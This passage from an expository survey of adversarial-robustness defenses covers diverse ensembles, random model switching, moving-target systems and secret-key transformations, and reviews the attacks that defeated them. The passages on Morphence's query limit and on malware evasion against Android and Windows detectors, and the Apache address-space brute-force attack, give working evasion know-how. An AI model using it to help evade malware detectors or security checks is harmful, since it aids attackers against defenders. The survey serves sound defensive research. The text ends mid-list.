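ADP compares predictions on unaltered photos. Two members can prefer different wrong labels there and still be vulnerable to the same small change. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, therefore compare the members' gradients. Two models whose gradients point the same way are weak in the same direction. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. With gₐ as the gradient of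 member a, the method adds a gradient alignment loss (GAL) to the ordinary training loss:

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)), summed over all pairs of members.

This is a smooth stand-in for the highest similarity between any two members, which is harder to minimize directly.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested only transferred attacks. Their attacker knows the architecture and the training data, trains an ensemble of five models as a surrogate, and makes adversarial examples against it. The table gives the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 under five such attacks for ensembles of a small convolutional network. Ensemble adversarial training, an earlier method, trains a model on adversarial examples made against other models.

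| Ensemble | No attack | Changes up to 0.03 | Changes up to 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.1% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| GAL | 82.4% | 35.0% | 5.6% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 82.9% | 59.9% | 38.6% |
| Both methods | 80.5% | 66.9% | 54.2% |

An ensemble of five ordinary models gave almost no protection, even though the attacker never saw them. GAL helped considerably against the smaller changes, but ensemble adversarial training helped more and lost no more accuracy on ordinary photos than GAL did. Combining the two methods worked best under attack, so differences between the members do add some protection beyond what adversarial training provides.

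A different group from the ME-Net team, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, argued that neither ADP nor GAL targets the actual cause of transfer, which they take to be the fragile patterns that models have in common. Their method finds these patterns and trains the other members not to rely on them. Take a photo of a dog, x, and a photo of a ship, s. For member j, the method searches for an image that stays close to the ship but produces nearly the same internal activations in that member as the dog does:

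x′ⱼ = the image z that minimizes ‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖², with every pixel of z within ε of s,

where fⱼ(z) is the output of one of the member's inner layers. The result looks like a ship to a person and like a dog to member j. Training then teaches every other member i to call it a ship, by minimizing

Σ Lᵢ(x′ⱼ, "ship"), summed over all members j other than i.

In DVERGE, the members take turns training, so each learns to resist images that fool the others. Adversarial training instead uses images that fool the model being trained, which must then give up fragile patterns altogether. DVERGE lets each member keep some fragile patterns as long as the others use different ones, which preserves more accuracy on ordinary photos. Yang and colleagues report that DVERGE nearly eliminated the transfer of attacks between members. They designed it against transferred attacks and claim satisfactory white-box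 robustness only when it is combined with adversarial training.

TRS, short for Transferability Reduced Smooth, makes gradients perpendicular and also makes the members smoother, as *Learning from Peers* (2025) summarizes it. Smoothness matters because a gradient describes a model only in the immediate neighborhood of an image. If a member's gradient can change by at most β per unit of distance, its loss after a change δ satisfies

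L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + g · δ + (β/2)‖δ‖².

When the attacker moves along another member's gradient and that gradient is perpendicular to g, g · δ is zero. Only the last term can then raise the loss, and smoothness keeps that term small.

Another form of smoothing, which limits how fast each member's output can change rather than its gradient, can weaken the ensemble. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that it made the members individually more robust but also more alike, so attacks transferred between them more often.

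### How far perpendicular gradients go

Perpendicular gradients can stop transfer between members and still leave the ensemble open to a combined attack. Suppose three members have gradients of length 1, all at right angles. An attacker who moves the image a distance d along one gradient raises that member's loss by about d and leaves the other two roughly unchanged. But the attacker can also move the same distance in the direction of the three gradients' sum:

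δ = d · (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)/√3.

This raises every member's loss by d/√3, about 58 percent of the increase from an attack aimed at one member. To get the full effect on all three, the attacker needs a change √3, or about 1.73, times as large. With K members the factor is √K, so 25 perfectly perpendicular members would only require a change five times as large.

Opposed gradients would be better for the defender, but three or more gradients can't all point in opposite directions. For K gradients, the average pairwise cosine similarity can't fall below −1/(K − 1). Three gradients are furthest apart at 120 degrees, and an attacker who moves midway between two of them still raises each of those models' losses half as much as a step of the same size along that model's own gradient would. That may be enough to win two votes out of three.

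These calculations apply to small changes measured as straight-line distance, and they are approximate because real losses curve. They still explain how a defense can perform well against transferred images but poorly against an attacker who has the weights. The extra distance helps if it pushes the required change past the permitted limit, so the results depend on how close to that limit an attacker already had to go to fool the undefended members.

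### What happened to ADP and EMPIR

Pang and colleagues had tested ADP with seven kinds of white-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that three of these were nearly identical and used only ten steps. Each step was a tenth of the permitted change, so an attack could reach the edge of the limit only if every step went in the same direction. In one result, the diverse ensemble also appeared more robust than an adversarially trained model, which was suspicious.

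In the original evaluation, the released ensemble had 48.4 percent accuracy against attacks limited to a change of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels. At the same limit, tripling the attack's step size reduced accuracy to 26 percent, using 250 steps reduced it to 10 percent, and trying three random starting points reduced it to 7 percent. A different attack then targeted the images the ensemble still classified correctly. It starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary toward the original. After a few repetitions, accuracy was 0 percent.

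This attack needed no special method for ensembles. ADP may have made its members harder to attack with a few short steps, but adversarial examples still existed within a third of the distance that CIFAR-10 tests usually allow.

EMPIR takes a vote among three models that differ in numerical precision. One has ordinary precision, and the other two have weights and activations that can take only a few values. In the CIFAR-10 version, both low-precision models use 2-bit activations, which allow four values, and one uses 4-bit weights while the other uses 2-bit weights. The designers had already supplied an approximate gradient for the rounding, in the style of BPDA.

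Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three models' probabilities and ran an ordinary attack on the average. This target is imperfect because the attacker needs only two of the three votes, so effort spent on the third model is wasted. They expected to have to improve the attack, but 100 steps were enough to cut accuracy to 1.5 percent at the usual perturbation limit of 0.031.

Tramèr and colleagues also broke an ensemble based on error-correcting codes. Each member learns to answer 0 or 1 according to a random division of the classes, and the ensemble picks the class whose expected answers best match the members' actual ones. The ensemble should therefore tolerate a few wrong members, just as a coded message tolerates a few flipped bits. Its designers had measured 57 percent accuracy against image changes of up to 0.031, but their code took logarithms in a way that made gradients numerically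 unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed those steps, tried every wrong label as a target from several starting points, and reduced accuracy to below 5 percent. Although the members had learned different tasks, they all saw the same photo, and one small change to it could flip enough of their answers to change the ensemble's choice.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built an ensemble inside a single network. They noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, its intermediate layers still mostly represent a dog, so they attached a small classifier to each of several layers and combined the classifiers' predictions. The network also receives each image at four resolutions at once, with random noise, shifts and changes of color, an idea they took from the constant small movements of the human eye.

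Their rule for combining the predictions, CrossMax, is meant to prevent one strongly fooled member from deciding the result. It has three steps:

1. Subtract each member's highest score from all its scores, so that its favorite label gets 0.
2. For each label, subtract the highest score that any member now gives it.
3. For each label, take the median of the members' scores, or the k-th highest, and pick the label with the best result.

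In the earlier example, two members score "dog" at 2 and "cat" at 0, while the fooled member scores "dog" at 0 and "cat" at 6. After the first step, the scores for "dog" are 0, 0 and −6 and those for "cat" are −2, −2 and 0. The second step doesn't change these scores. The medians are 0 for "dog" and −2 for "cat", so the fooled member no longer determines the answer.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at the usual limit of 8 levels. With some adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78 and 51 percent, which would have beaten the best published defenses. They also found that attacks on the network changed images in ways people could interpret. An image optimized so that the network would classify it as a cat acquired catlike features, an effect earlier researchers had seen in robust models.

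Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with the official code. Their plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, most of which came from the defense's random steps. To test the original attack, they altered the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60 percent of the time.

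CrossMax also made the ensemble harder to attack. It takes each label's score from one member at a time, and that member can change with every small step, so the gradient is a poor guide to what will fool the ensemble. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version and tested the resulting images on the real defense. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images after each addition to their attack.

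| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original tests | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images made on the version with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, up to 100 draws per step, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

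The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came when the attack ignored CrossMax. The intermediate layers had seemed resistant because earlier attacks targeted the network's final answer. An attack on the average of all the layers' predictions found image changes that fooled most of the layers together.

In the first version of their report, Zhang's team ran the attack in several stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the permitted limit. Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version, in which a separate program checks the saved images. The new evaluation does not cover the larger or adversarially trained networks, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. The 78 and 51 percent reported for those networks remain untested by this attack, though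 AutoAttack is clearly an unreliable measure of this design's robustness.

### Diversity results since 2025

Recent papers on diverse ensembles make more modest claims. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* proposes LOTOS, a training method that counteracts the loss of diversity caused by smoothing. LOTOS reduced the transfer of adversarial inputs between ensemble members and made the ensemble more robust to black-box attacks and non-adversarial noise. *Two is Better than One* (2025) builds compact ensembles with a choice of diversity methods. With ResNet18 networks, switching between ADP, GAL, DVERGE and a fourth method changed each reported score by less than two points. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) still describes adversarial training as the standard defense.

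The most relevant white-box result concerns groups of separate models rather than models that vote on one answer. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) find the smallest number of altered versions of each image that together fool a chosen share of the models in a group, then divide it by the number of models. If two versions are enough for a group of 20, the result is 0.1. This measure falls between the two usual ones, since the attack success rate allows a new input for every model and the transfer rate allows only one for all of them.

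Checking every possible set of inputs would take too long, so they attack all the models jointly, set aside those that the resulting image fools, and repeat on the rest. If each joint attack found the image that fools the most remaining models, the count for 17 models out of 20 would be at most 3.8 times the true minimum. Real attacks are not guaranteed to find that image. The count is still an upper limit on the minimum, because a stronger attack might need fewer inputs.

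They compared three groups of MNIST classifiers. Members of the first group differed only in their random starting weights. Members of the second also differed in training data and methods, and members of the third differed in architecture as well. The attacker needed the most inputs against the third group, which kept its advantage when the attacker could make larger changes. Part of this advantage may reflect stronger individual models, because the measure takes its maximum value of 1 whenever the attack can't fool enough of the group.

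Their distillation experiment is easier to interpret. They further trained each of 20 of the most varied classifiers on 240,000 images of digits labeled by a single teacher model. Attacks on individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before, but the attacker needed substantially fewer inputs to fool 85 percent of the group. Testing each model alone would not have revealed this change. The researchers also report lower values for groups of language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus than for the original models.

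## Does switching between models at random or over time help?

An ensemble that votes gives the attacker one fixed target, the combined model. A defender can instead pick one model at random to answer each input, so the attacker has to choose an input without knowing which model will receive it. This also takes less computation than voting, because only one model runs per input. Other systems replace their models over time, so that an input that works today may fail next week.

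### The switching game

Suppose a defender has n models and draws one at random for each input. The attacker knows all the models and the odds but not the result of the draw. The attacker prepares an input on one of the models. It always fools that model, and it fools each of the others with probability r, the transfer rate. If all n models are equally likely, the input succeeds with probability

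P = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n = r + (1 − r)/n.

| Models in the pool | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 68% |
| 20 | 5% | 34% | 62% |
| 100 | 1% | 31% | 60% |

The attacker's success rate never falls below r, and most of the benefit comes from the first few models. At r = 0.3, going from one model to five lowers the success rate by 56 percentage points, while going from five to 20 lowers it by only about ten more. If a thousand customers all switch among the same 20 models, one prepared input still works on about 335 of them on the first try, and on more if the attacker resends it.

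The formula also assumes that the attacker optimizes an input against one model and relies on it transferring to the others. An attacker who knows the pool can optimize an input against all the models together, as in an attack on an ensemble. If the input fools k of the n models, it succeeds with probability k/n. If it fools all of them, it always succeeds, regardless of the odds or timing of the draw.

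### MTDeep: choosing the odds

Some models are easier to fool than others, so picking among them with equal odds is rarely best. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) calculates the odds from a Stackelberg game, in which the defender first commits to the odds and the attacker, who can learn them by watching the system, then picks the attack that does best against them. The calculation also counts accuracy for honest users, weighted by how common they are, so if nobody attacks, the most accurate model answers every time.

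An experiment tested this on handwritten digits with three types of network. The attacker had three single-step attacks, one made for each network. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. The last two rows are calculated from the rates above them and the probabilities that the game produced, which were 27.4, 6.1 and 66.5 percent.

| Network that answers | Attack made for the convolutional network | Attack made for the perceptron | Attack made for the recurrent network |
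|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.4% | 52.5% | 25.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 63.6% | 98.0% | 61.9% |
| Recurrent | 64.3% | 75.9% | 90.4% |
| Random, equal odds | 72.1% | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Random, MTDeep's odds | 70.8% | 70.8% | 70.8% |

MTDeep picks networks with probabilities that make the three attacks equally effective, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. The attack designed for the best single network, the convolutional one, would fool it 88.4 percent of the time. Switching lowers the attacker's success rate to 71 percent, which is still very high.

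On ImageNet, MTDeep switched among six well-known networks, and the attacker had a universal perturbation for each. These perturbations fooled the other five networks 52 percent of the time on average. Switching raised the worst-case accuracy from about 22 percent for the best single network to 42 percent. The corresponding attack success rate, 58 percent, is close to the 60 percent that the formula gives for six models and r = 0.52, so transfer was already the main limit on the defense.

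Switching between models with badly chosen odds can be worse than not switching. When the three digit networks had been adversarially trained, the strongest attack succeeded 20 percent of the time on the convolutional network, 10 percent on the perceptron and 40 percent on the recurrent network. With equal odds, it would succeed 23 percent of the time, so using the convolutional network alone was safer. By the same published rates, switching between only the convolutional network and the perceptron, at odds of about 60 to 40, would limit every attack to a success rate of 16 percent. However, the rates for the strongest attack come from only 20 images.

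The main weakness of these tests is that each attack targeted a single network. The game finds the best odds of choosing each network against a given list of attacks, and Sengupta and colleagues left out the most threatening attack, an input optimized against the whole pool.

### When a random choice beats the best fixed model

Pinot and colleagues argued in 2020 that for any deterministic classifier, a more robust randomized one exists, at least against attackers who don't randomize. Meunier and colleagues extended the result in 2021 to include attackers who do. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) summarizes both results. Even if a more robust randomized classifier exists, switching at random among a particular set of models may not improve robustness.

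A small calculation shows what the pool needs. Take two classifiers, A and B, and an attacker who knows both. Within the permitted change, the attacker can fool

- only A on a share a of the inputs,
- only B on a share b,
- either one, but never both with the same change, on a share c,
- both with the same change on a share d.

Used alone, A fails on a + c + d of the inputs and B on b + c + d. If the defender uses A with probability p, the expected failure rate is

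pa + (1 − p)b + c · max(p, 1 − p) + d,

because on the share c the attacker goes after whichever model is more likely to answer. This expression is a straight line on either side of p = ½, so its lowest value is always at p = 0, ½ or 1. An even split improves on the better single classifier by

(c − |a − b|)/2.

Random choice therefore helps only if c is larger than the gap between the two classifiers' failure rates. With a = 0.10, b = 0.15, c = 0.20 and d = 0.25, A alone fails on 55 percent of inputs and the even split on 47.5 percent. If c is 0.04 and the other values stay the same, A alone fails on 39 percent and the even split on 39.5 percent, so the defender should use A alone. Random choice never helps on the share d, where one change fools both classifiers.

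As with voting ensembles, a low transfer rate between A and B doesn't make d small, because the attacker can look for a different change that fools both.

For problems with two labels, such as malicious and benign, a fixed rule can always do at least as well as random switching. Suppose an attacker can alter a malicious file until a randomly drawn model flags it only 70 percent of the time, so it escapes 30 percent of the time. A defender could instead run all the models and flag the file if the share that call it malicious, weighted by each model's chance of being drawn, exceeds a threshold t. The altered file then escapes if t is 0.7 or more, which is true of 30 percent of the thresholds between 0 and 1. Likewise, a benign file that random switching would flag 10 percent of the time causes a false alarm at 10 percent of thresholds. Averaged over all thresholds, the errors are the same as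 with random switching, so at least one threshold must do as well or better. Random switching is still faster, because the fixed rule has to run every model.

### How a standard attack missed the weakness

Pinot and colleagues also built randomized pairs of networks that appeared about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network. They trained the first network adversarially and the second on adversarial examples made for the first. They tested the pair with an attack that follows the gradient of the average loss, as in EOT. With only two models, the attacker can compute the average exactly, so the test looks thorough.

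Dbouk and Shanbhag show that attacking the average loss can fail badly. In the earlier example with two transformations, averaging led the attacker to a change that worked on both. If no such change is within reach, averaging can lead to one that works on neither. Suppose two models have margins 0.8 − a and 0.8 − b, where a negative margin means an error, and the attacker can choose any a and b with a² + b² ≤ 1. Choosing a = 1 and b = 0 fools the first model, so the attack succeeds half the time. But the total logistic loss is higher at a = b = 0.71 (1.30 instead of 1.17), so an attack on the average loss chooses that point. Both margins are still 0.09 there, so the attack fools neither model.

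For linear classifiers, attacking the average loss of a randomized ensemble is provably equivalent, at each step, to attacking an auxiliary classifier. This classifier is a weighted blend of the ensemble's members, and the defender never uses it. If the members' gradients cancel out, the blend has zero gradient and the attack stops making progress. Training methods that push the members' gradients apart, such as GAL and TRS, can therefore make a randomized ensemble look robust without making it robust.

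Their own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), takes each model in turn, starting with the one most likely to be used. It estimates the model's nearest decision boundary and changes the input just enough to cross it, given the changes already made. It then scales the total change to the permitted size and keeps it unless expected accuracy has gone up. For neural networks, it repeats this in many small steps, treating each network as linear at every step. If the models are linear, have two classes and all classify an input correctly, ARC is guaranteed to find a change that fools at least one of them whenever such a change exists, though not necessarily the most harmful one.

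| Data and network | Single adversarially trained network | Random pair, attack on average loss | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The table gives robust accuracy against changes of up to 8 brightness levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. Under ARC, every pair did worse than the single network it was meant to improve on. Adding more random starting points, the usual check, would not have revealed this. Ten restarts made the attack on the average loss slightly weaker, because the attack kept the result with the highest average loss.

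The odds that worked best against the attack on the average loss also suggest that this attack was missing some adversarial examples. They sent about 90 percent of inputs to the first network, but in the two-classifier calculation above, a 90–10 split can never beat both an even split and a single model. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the odds under ARC, the pair was always most robust when the first network handled every input.

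They also tested three DVERGE networks, which were trained not to share weaknesses. Each was about 87 percent robust to attacks made on the others, a transfer rate of roughly 13 percent. At that rate, the switching formula predicts an attack success rate of about 42 percent, or a robust accuracy of about 58 percent. An attack on the average loss reduced accuracy to 43.4 percent, and ARC reduced it to 14.9 percent. For accuracy to fall that low, many single inputs must have fooled two or all three networks, despite the low transfer between them.

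ARC's results do not rule out a robust randomized ensemble. Dbouk and Shanbhag consider the approach promising because it needs little computation, but they call for better training methods and for defenses that come with proofs.

### Switching paths inside one network

A defender can get many variants of a network without training a whole network for each one by switching parts of it. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) divides a network into blocks and trains several interchangeable versions of each block. Each input takes a random route through one version of every block. Two blocks with 30 versions each give 900 routes, all trained to work about as well as the original network.

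In the paper's tests, a standard gradient attack failed 29.2 percent of the time on the original network, 61.0 percent with 100 routes, 66.7 percent with 400 and 69.7 percent with 900. The gains shrink as the pool grows, as in the switching game. The paper also reports good results against attackers who adjusted for the randomness.

Their explanation is that a successful attack must find a weakness common to all the routes. This overstates what an attack needs, since an input that fools 80 percent of the routes succeeds 80 percent of the time. The network's gradients also varied much more between draws than those of earlier randomized defenses. Sitawarin's tests of random transformations showed that noisy gradients can stop an attack from finding adversarial examples that exist, so the 69.7 percent figure may be too high.

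### Goodfellow's argument for models that keep changing

If the pool of models and the odds of choosing each one are fixed, the average answer to an input never changes. Goodfellow (2019) argues in *A Research Agenda* that any such defense remains a fixed target, whether or not it uses randomness. Researchers usually measure robust accuracy on test inputs drawn independently of one another, but a real attacker can find one input that causes a mistake and send it repeatedly.

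Suppose a classifier gets 2 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 photos wrong. An attacker who may submit 10,000 photos needs about 50 tries to find a mistake and can then repeat it 9,950 times, for an error rate of 99.5 percent. With an ordinary error rate of r and m submissions, the expected error rate under this attack is

(m − 1/r)/m.

To keep it at 5 percent over 10,000 submissions, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000. Adversarial training doesn't help here, because the attacker hasn't altered any photos, and it often raises the ordinary error rate slightly. Fixed randomness helps only a little. Goodfellow calculates that if the right label is not the most probable answer for even one photo, the attacker can find that photo and get an error more than half the time.

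A deliberately simple example of a dynamic defense is a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to answer if it sees the same one again. The attacker must then find a new mistake each time. But the classifier would also refuse honest users, who may submit the same email thousands of times, and an attacker can change a pixel to avoid an exact match. An attacker with a copy of the model can also collect thousands of different mistakes in private and use each one once, which produces an error rate of 100 percent.

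Goodfellow hopes for a better version of the defense, in which the attacker knows the model at some point but loses that knowledge as the model changes unpredictably. He expects it to also need query limits and models that can refuse doubtful inputs. How quickly the model must change depends on the setting. Someone testing trick glasses at a guarded entrance risks arrest with each failure. But someone looking for a fake image that passes a detector can upload candidates from anonymous accounts and needs only one success before spreading the image widely.

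Under his refusal rule, a prepared input can still work once on every customer if each customer's classifier stores only the inputs it has received. To stop the input after its first use, the classifiers would need to share a record of past inputs.

### Systems that replace their models

| System | What moves | When |
|---|---|---|
| MTDeep | Which network in a fixed pool answers | At every input |
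| Hierarchical random switching | The route through one network | At every input |
| fMTD | A set of models, retrained on each device | After an update or when the device is idle |
| Morphence | The whole pool of models | After a set number of queries |

fMTD, where the "f" stands for "fork", is a defense for cameras in cars and other devices. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, designed it for attackers who buy one product, extract the factory model and prepare inputs for every product of that type. They also criticize MTDeep, because an attacker who knows its three to six networks might find one input that fools them all.

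With fMTD, each device makes its own models. To make each one, it adds random noise to every weight of the factory model and retrains it on the original data until accuracy stops improving. For road signs, making 20 such models took about 45 minutes on a small computing board. The device then takes a majority vote of its models and treats disagreement as a sign of attack. Replacing old models with new ones from time to time changes the models an attacker has to fool.

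Adversarial examples made for the factory model fooled a newly trained model 7 percent of the time for digits and road signs and 17 percent for CIFAR-10. With 20 retrained models, fMTD correctly classified up to 98 percent of adversarial images. If a driver checks the signs that the models disagree on, nearly all attacks fail, but the driver must also check about one in every 25 unaltered signs.

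These transfer rates seem surprisingly low given that Gupta and colleagues found that retrained copies of a classifier share most of their adversarial examples. The size of the changes to the inputs probably explains much of the difference. Song and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which keeps changes small, and when they allowed larger changes on CIFAR-10, the attacks transferred more often.

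They also created every attack using only the factory model. In their threat model, the attacker has the training data and knows how each device draws its noise. Such an attacker could retrain a set of models the same way and optimize an image against all of them. This would be EOT with retraining as the random step, and the image might then work on devices whose models the attacker has never seen.

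After a set number of queries, Morphence replaces its whole pool of models with one it has prepared in advance. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) describes both the original system and an improved version. To build a pool, the system makes copies of a base model, adds noise to their weights, and retrains each on differently transformed images to make the copies less alike. Some copies also get adversarial training. For each input, the system uses the prediction of the most confident copy. The newer version adds a detector for unusual inputs and sends those to the adversarially trained copies.

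The limit on queries targets attackers who search by trial and error, because they have to start again with each new pool. But picking the most confident copy involves no randomness, so until the pool changes, the same input always gets the same answer. Every pool also descends from the same base model, so an input that works across many such copies could still work after the pool is replaced.

### Moving-target defenses for malware detection

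In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested four of these systems under the same conditions: MTDeep, Morphence, DeepMTD (the successor to fMTD) and StratDef. StratDef, which they designed themselves, switches among different kinds of models, not just neural networks. For comparison, they included an adversarially trained network, majority voting and veto voting, which flags a file as malicious if any one model does.

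They used two collections of Android apps, DREBIN and AndroZoo, and one of Windows programs, SLEIPNIR. They represented each file as a long list of features marked present or absent, and the attacks made only changes that should leave the malware working. For Windows programs, the attacks could add features but not remove them, which made evasion harder. The researchers did not build working malware from the altered lists.

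One attacker could only submit files and see the verdicts. Another also had the training data and the list of features. Neither knew that the target was a moving one. Both tried two approaches:

- In the transfer attack, the attacker trained four different types of surrogate model and submitted an altered file only if it fooled at least three of them.
- In the query attack, the attacker kept changing features to match those of harmless files until the target accepted the malware.

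Using a transfer attack, the attacker without training data evaded the most vulnerable defense 96.3 percent of the time on DREBIN, 96.1 percent on AndroZoo and 42.3 percent on SLEIPNIR. These rates count only files that had already fooled the surrogates, so they overstate the chance of success for an arbitrary piece of malware. The query attack evaded the defenses on average 72, 90 and 69 percent of the time on the same three datasets, respectively, so it did better than the transfer attack on SLEIPNIR's Windows programs.

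| Defense | Results against the attacker without training data | Altered files that worked again when resubmitted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMTD | Weak against both attacks | 100% |
| MTDeep | Weak against both attacks | 100% |
| Morphence | Transfer about 1% on SLEIPNIR; query attacks still evaded it | 100% |
| StratDef | Transfer below 1% on AndroZoo; query attack about 20% on DREBIN | 53–95% in the transfer attack |
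| Veto voting | Transfer 0% on SLEIPNIR; query attack about 20% on DREBIN | 100% |

The last column shows why many of the defenses failed. Rashid and Such resubmitted successful files 100 times, and they worked every time against every defense except StratDef. MTDeep's game had settled on a single model, so it never switched. DeepMTD makes new models only when it is idle, and its answers hardly varied. Since neither system switched in practice, their poor results are weak evidence of how well real switching would work.

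StratDef, which does switch between models, was among the hardest defenses to evade by transfer. This fits the idea that different types of model share fewer weaknesses, but the testers built StratDef themselves, so others need to confirm the result. StratDef also failed in some cases, especially against query attacks by the attacker who knew which features were common in harmless files. Veto voting did about as well without switching, as the argument about thresholds would suggest, but it raised many more false alarms, probably too many for a security team to accept.

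Attackers needed few queries. With surrogates trained on verdicts for only two files, the transfer attack evaded the defenses on the Android data about 40 percent of the time. With verdicts on more than 100 files, it evaded nearly all the moving-target systems on AndroZoo at least 80 percent of the time, with StratDef the exception. Most query attacks needed fewer than 100 queries per file on the Android data and fewer than 150 on SLEIPNIR, so a system that renews its models after thousands of queries gives an attacker ample time to succeed.

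Rashid and Such also showed that an attacker can find out how a defense changes its models. The attacker can submit the same files 100 times to see whether the answers vary. Morphence changes its pool of models after a set number of queries. To look for that limit, Rashid and Such submitted one file up to 10,000 times and found that the verdict changed between about 3,000 and 5,000 queries and again between 7,000 and 8,000. They concluded that the limit was at most 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can finish the attack before the pool changes. They therefore recommend that a defense change its models on its own schedule, regardless of what users do, and that designers assume attackers will learn its settings.

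Universal perturbations did much worse, evading the defenses an average of 20 percent of the time on DREBIN, 4.7 percent on SLEIPNIR and 3.3 percent on AndroZoo, though the highest rate for a single defense was 77 percent. The low averages seem encouraging for a defender worried about reuse, but Rashid and Such only looked through the altered files from their transfer attack for sets of changes that happened to recur. A deliberate search for changes that work on many files, like the one behind the Cylance bypass, could well do better against these defenses.

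## Can each deployment have its own secret variant?

If thousands of customers share a pool of models, an attacker can collect the models and attack them all at once. A vendor could instead give each customer a permanent, slightly different variant. Operating systems have used a similar defense since the early 2000s, randomizing where programs and their data sit in memory.

### Memory layouts that differ between machines

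Many attacks send a program more data than it has set aside space for. The extra data overwrites a stored address, and the program jumps to code that the attacker has chosen. The attacker must know where that code is in memory. If every machine has the same layout, one address works on all of them. Address-space randomization moves large regions of memory by a random offset when a program starts, so an address that is right on one machine is usually wrong on another.

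In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) measured how much work this randomization adds for an attacker. They attacked the Apache web server on 32-bit Linux, where the offset of the memory region they needed had 16 random bits, or 65,536 possible values. They tried these values one after another. A wrong guess crashed a worker process, which the server replaced with another that had the same layout. A right guess made the connection hang. The search needed 32,768 guesses on average and took 216 seconds.

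Drawing a new layout after each failed guess helps little. With a fixed offset, the attacker can rule out wrong values and needs about N/2 guesses on average for N possible values. Changing the offset after every guess raises the average to N, because each guess then has a 1/N chance of success. This at most doubles the work, the same as adding one random bit. Longer offsets help far more. Linux on 64-bit machines gives this region 28 random bits, which would lengthen the same attack from 216 seconds to about ten days.

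Counting the possible layouts can also overstate the protection. Standard attacks of this type needed two offsets, with a total of 40 random bits. Shacham and colleagues needed only the 16-bit offset, because instead of the 24-bit offset they used addresses that the program had left in memory.

### Secret keys for detectors and classifiers

Two detectors of malicious network traffic applied a similar idea to machine learning. Anagram (2006) used a secret random mask to divide each message into parts that it checked separately, and KIDS (2010) used a secret key to decide where to split a message into words. Keeping the mask or key secret was meant to prevent attackers from disguising an attack as normal traffic. Tapiador and colleagues later found that an attacker who can send test messages to KIDS and see its responses can recover the key with only a small number of messages, because each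 response depends on the key and reveals a little about it.

Taran and colleagues used secret keys to defend image classifiers in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018). The key determines a transformation, such as a particular reordering of the pixels. The developer trains the classifier on transformed images, and the deployed system applies the same transformation to each incoming image. An attacker without the key can't reproduce the transformation, so they can't calculate how the classifier will respond to a change in the image.

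Transforming the image this way can destroy information that the classifier needs. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019) combines several channels, each with its own keyed transformation, to make up for the loss. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) instead transforms the image in small blocks and leaves each block in its place, which preserves the overall picture. A block of 4 × 4 pixels contains 48 numbers, three color values for each pixel. One version of the defense shuffles these numbers in an order the key determines, another flips bits, and a third encrypts values.

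The encrypting version correctly classified 92.30 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 91.48 percent of images altered by a gradient attack of up to 8 brightness levels. On ImageNet, the figures were 72.18 and 71.43 percent. Adversarial training usually leaves a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 50 percent accuracy under such an attack, so the claimed accuracy was unusually high. The attacker had the classifier's weights and knew the algorithm, but ran the attack with a wrong key.

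### An attack that does not need the key

The attacker in that test was following the gradients of a system that nobody uses, since the weights fit only the right key. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, found a way to get useful gradients without the key. They call it a parametric bypass approximation, and it has three steps:

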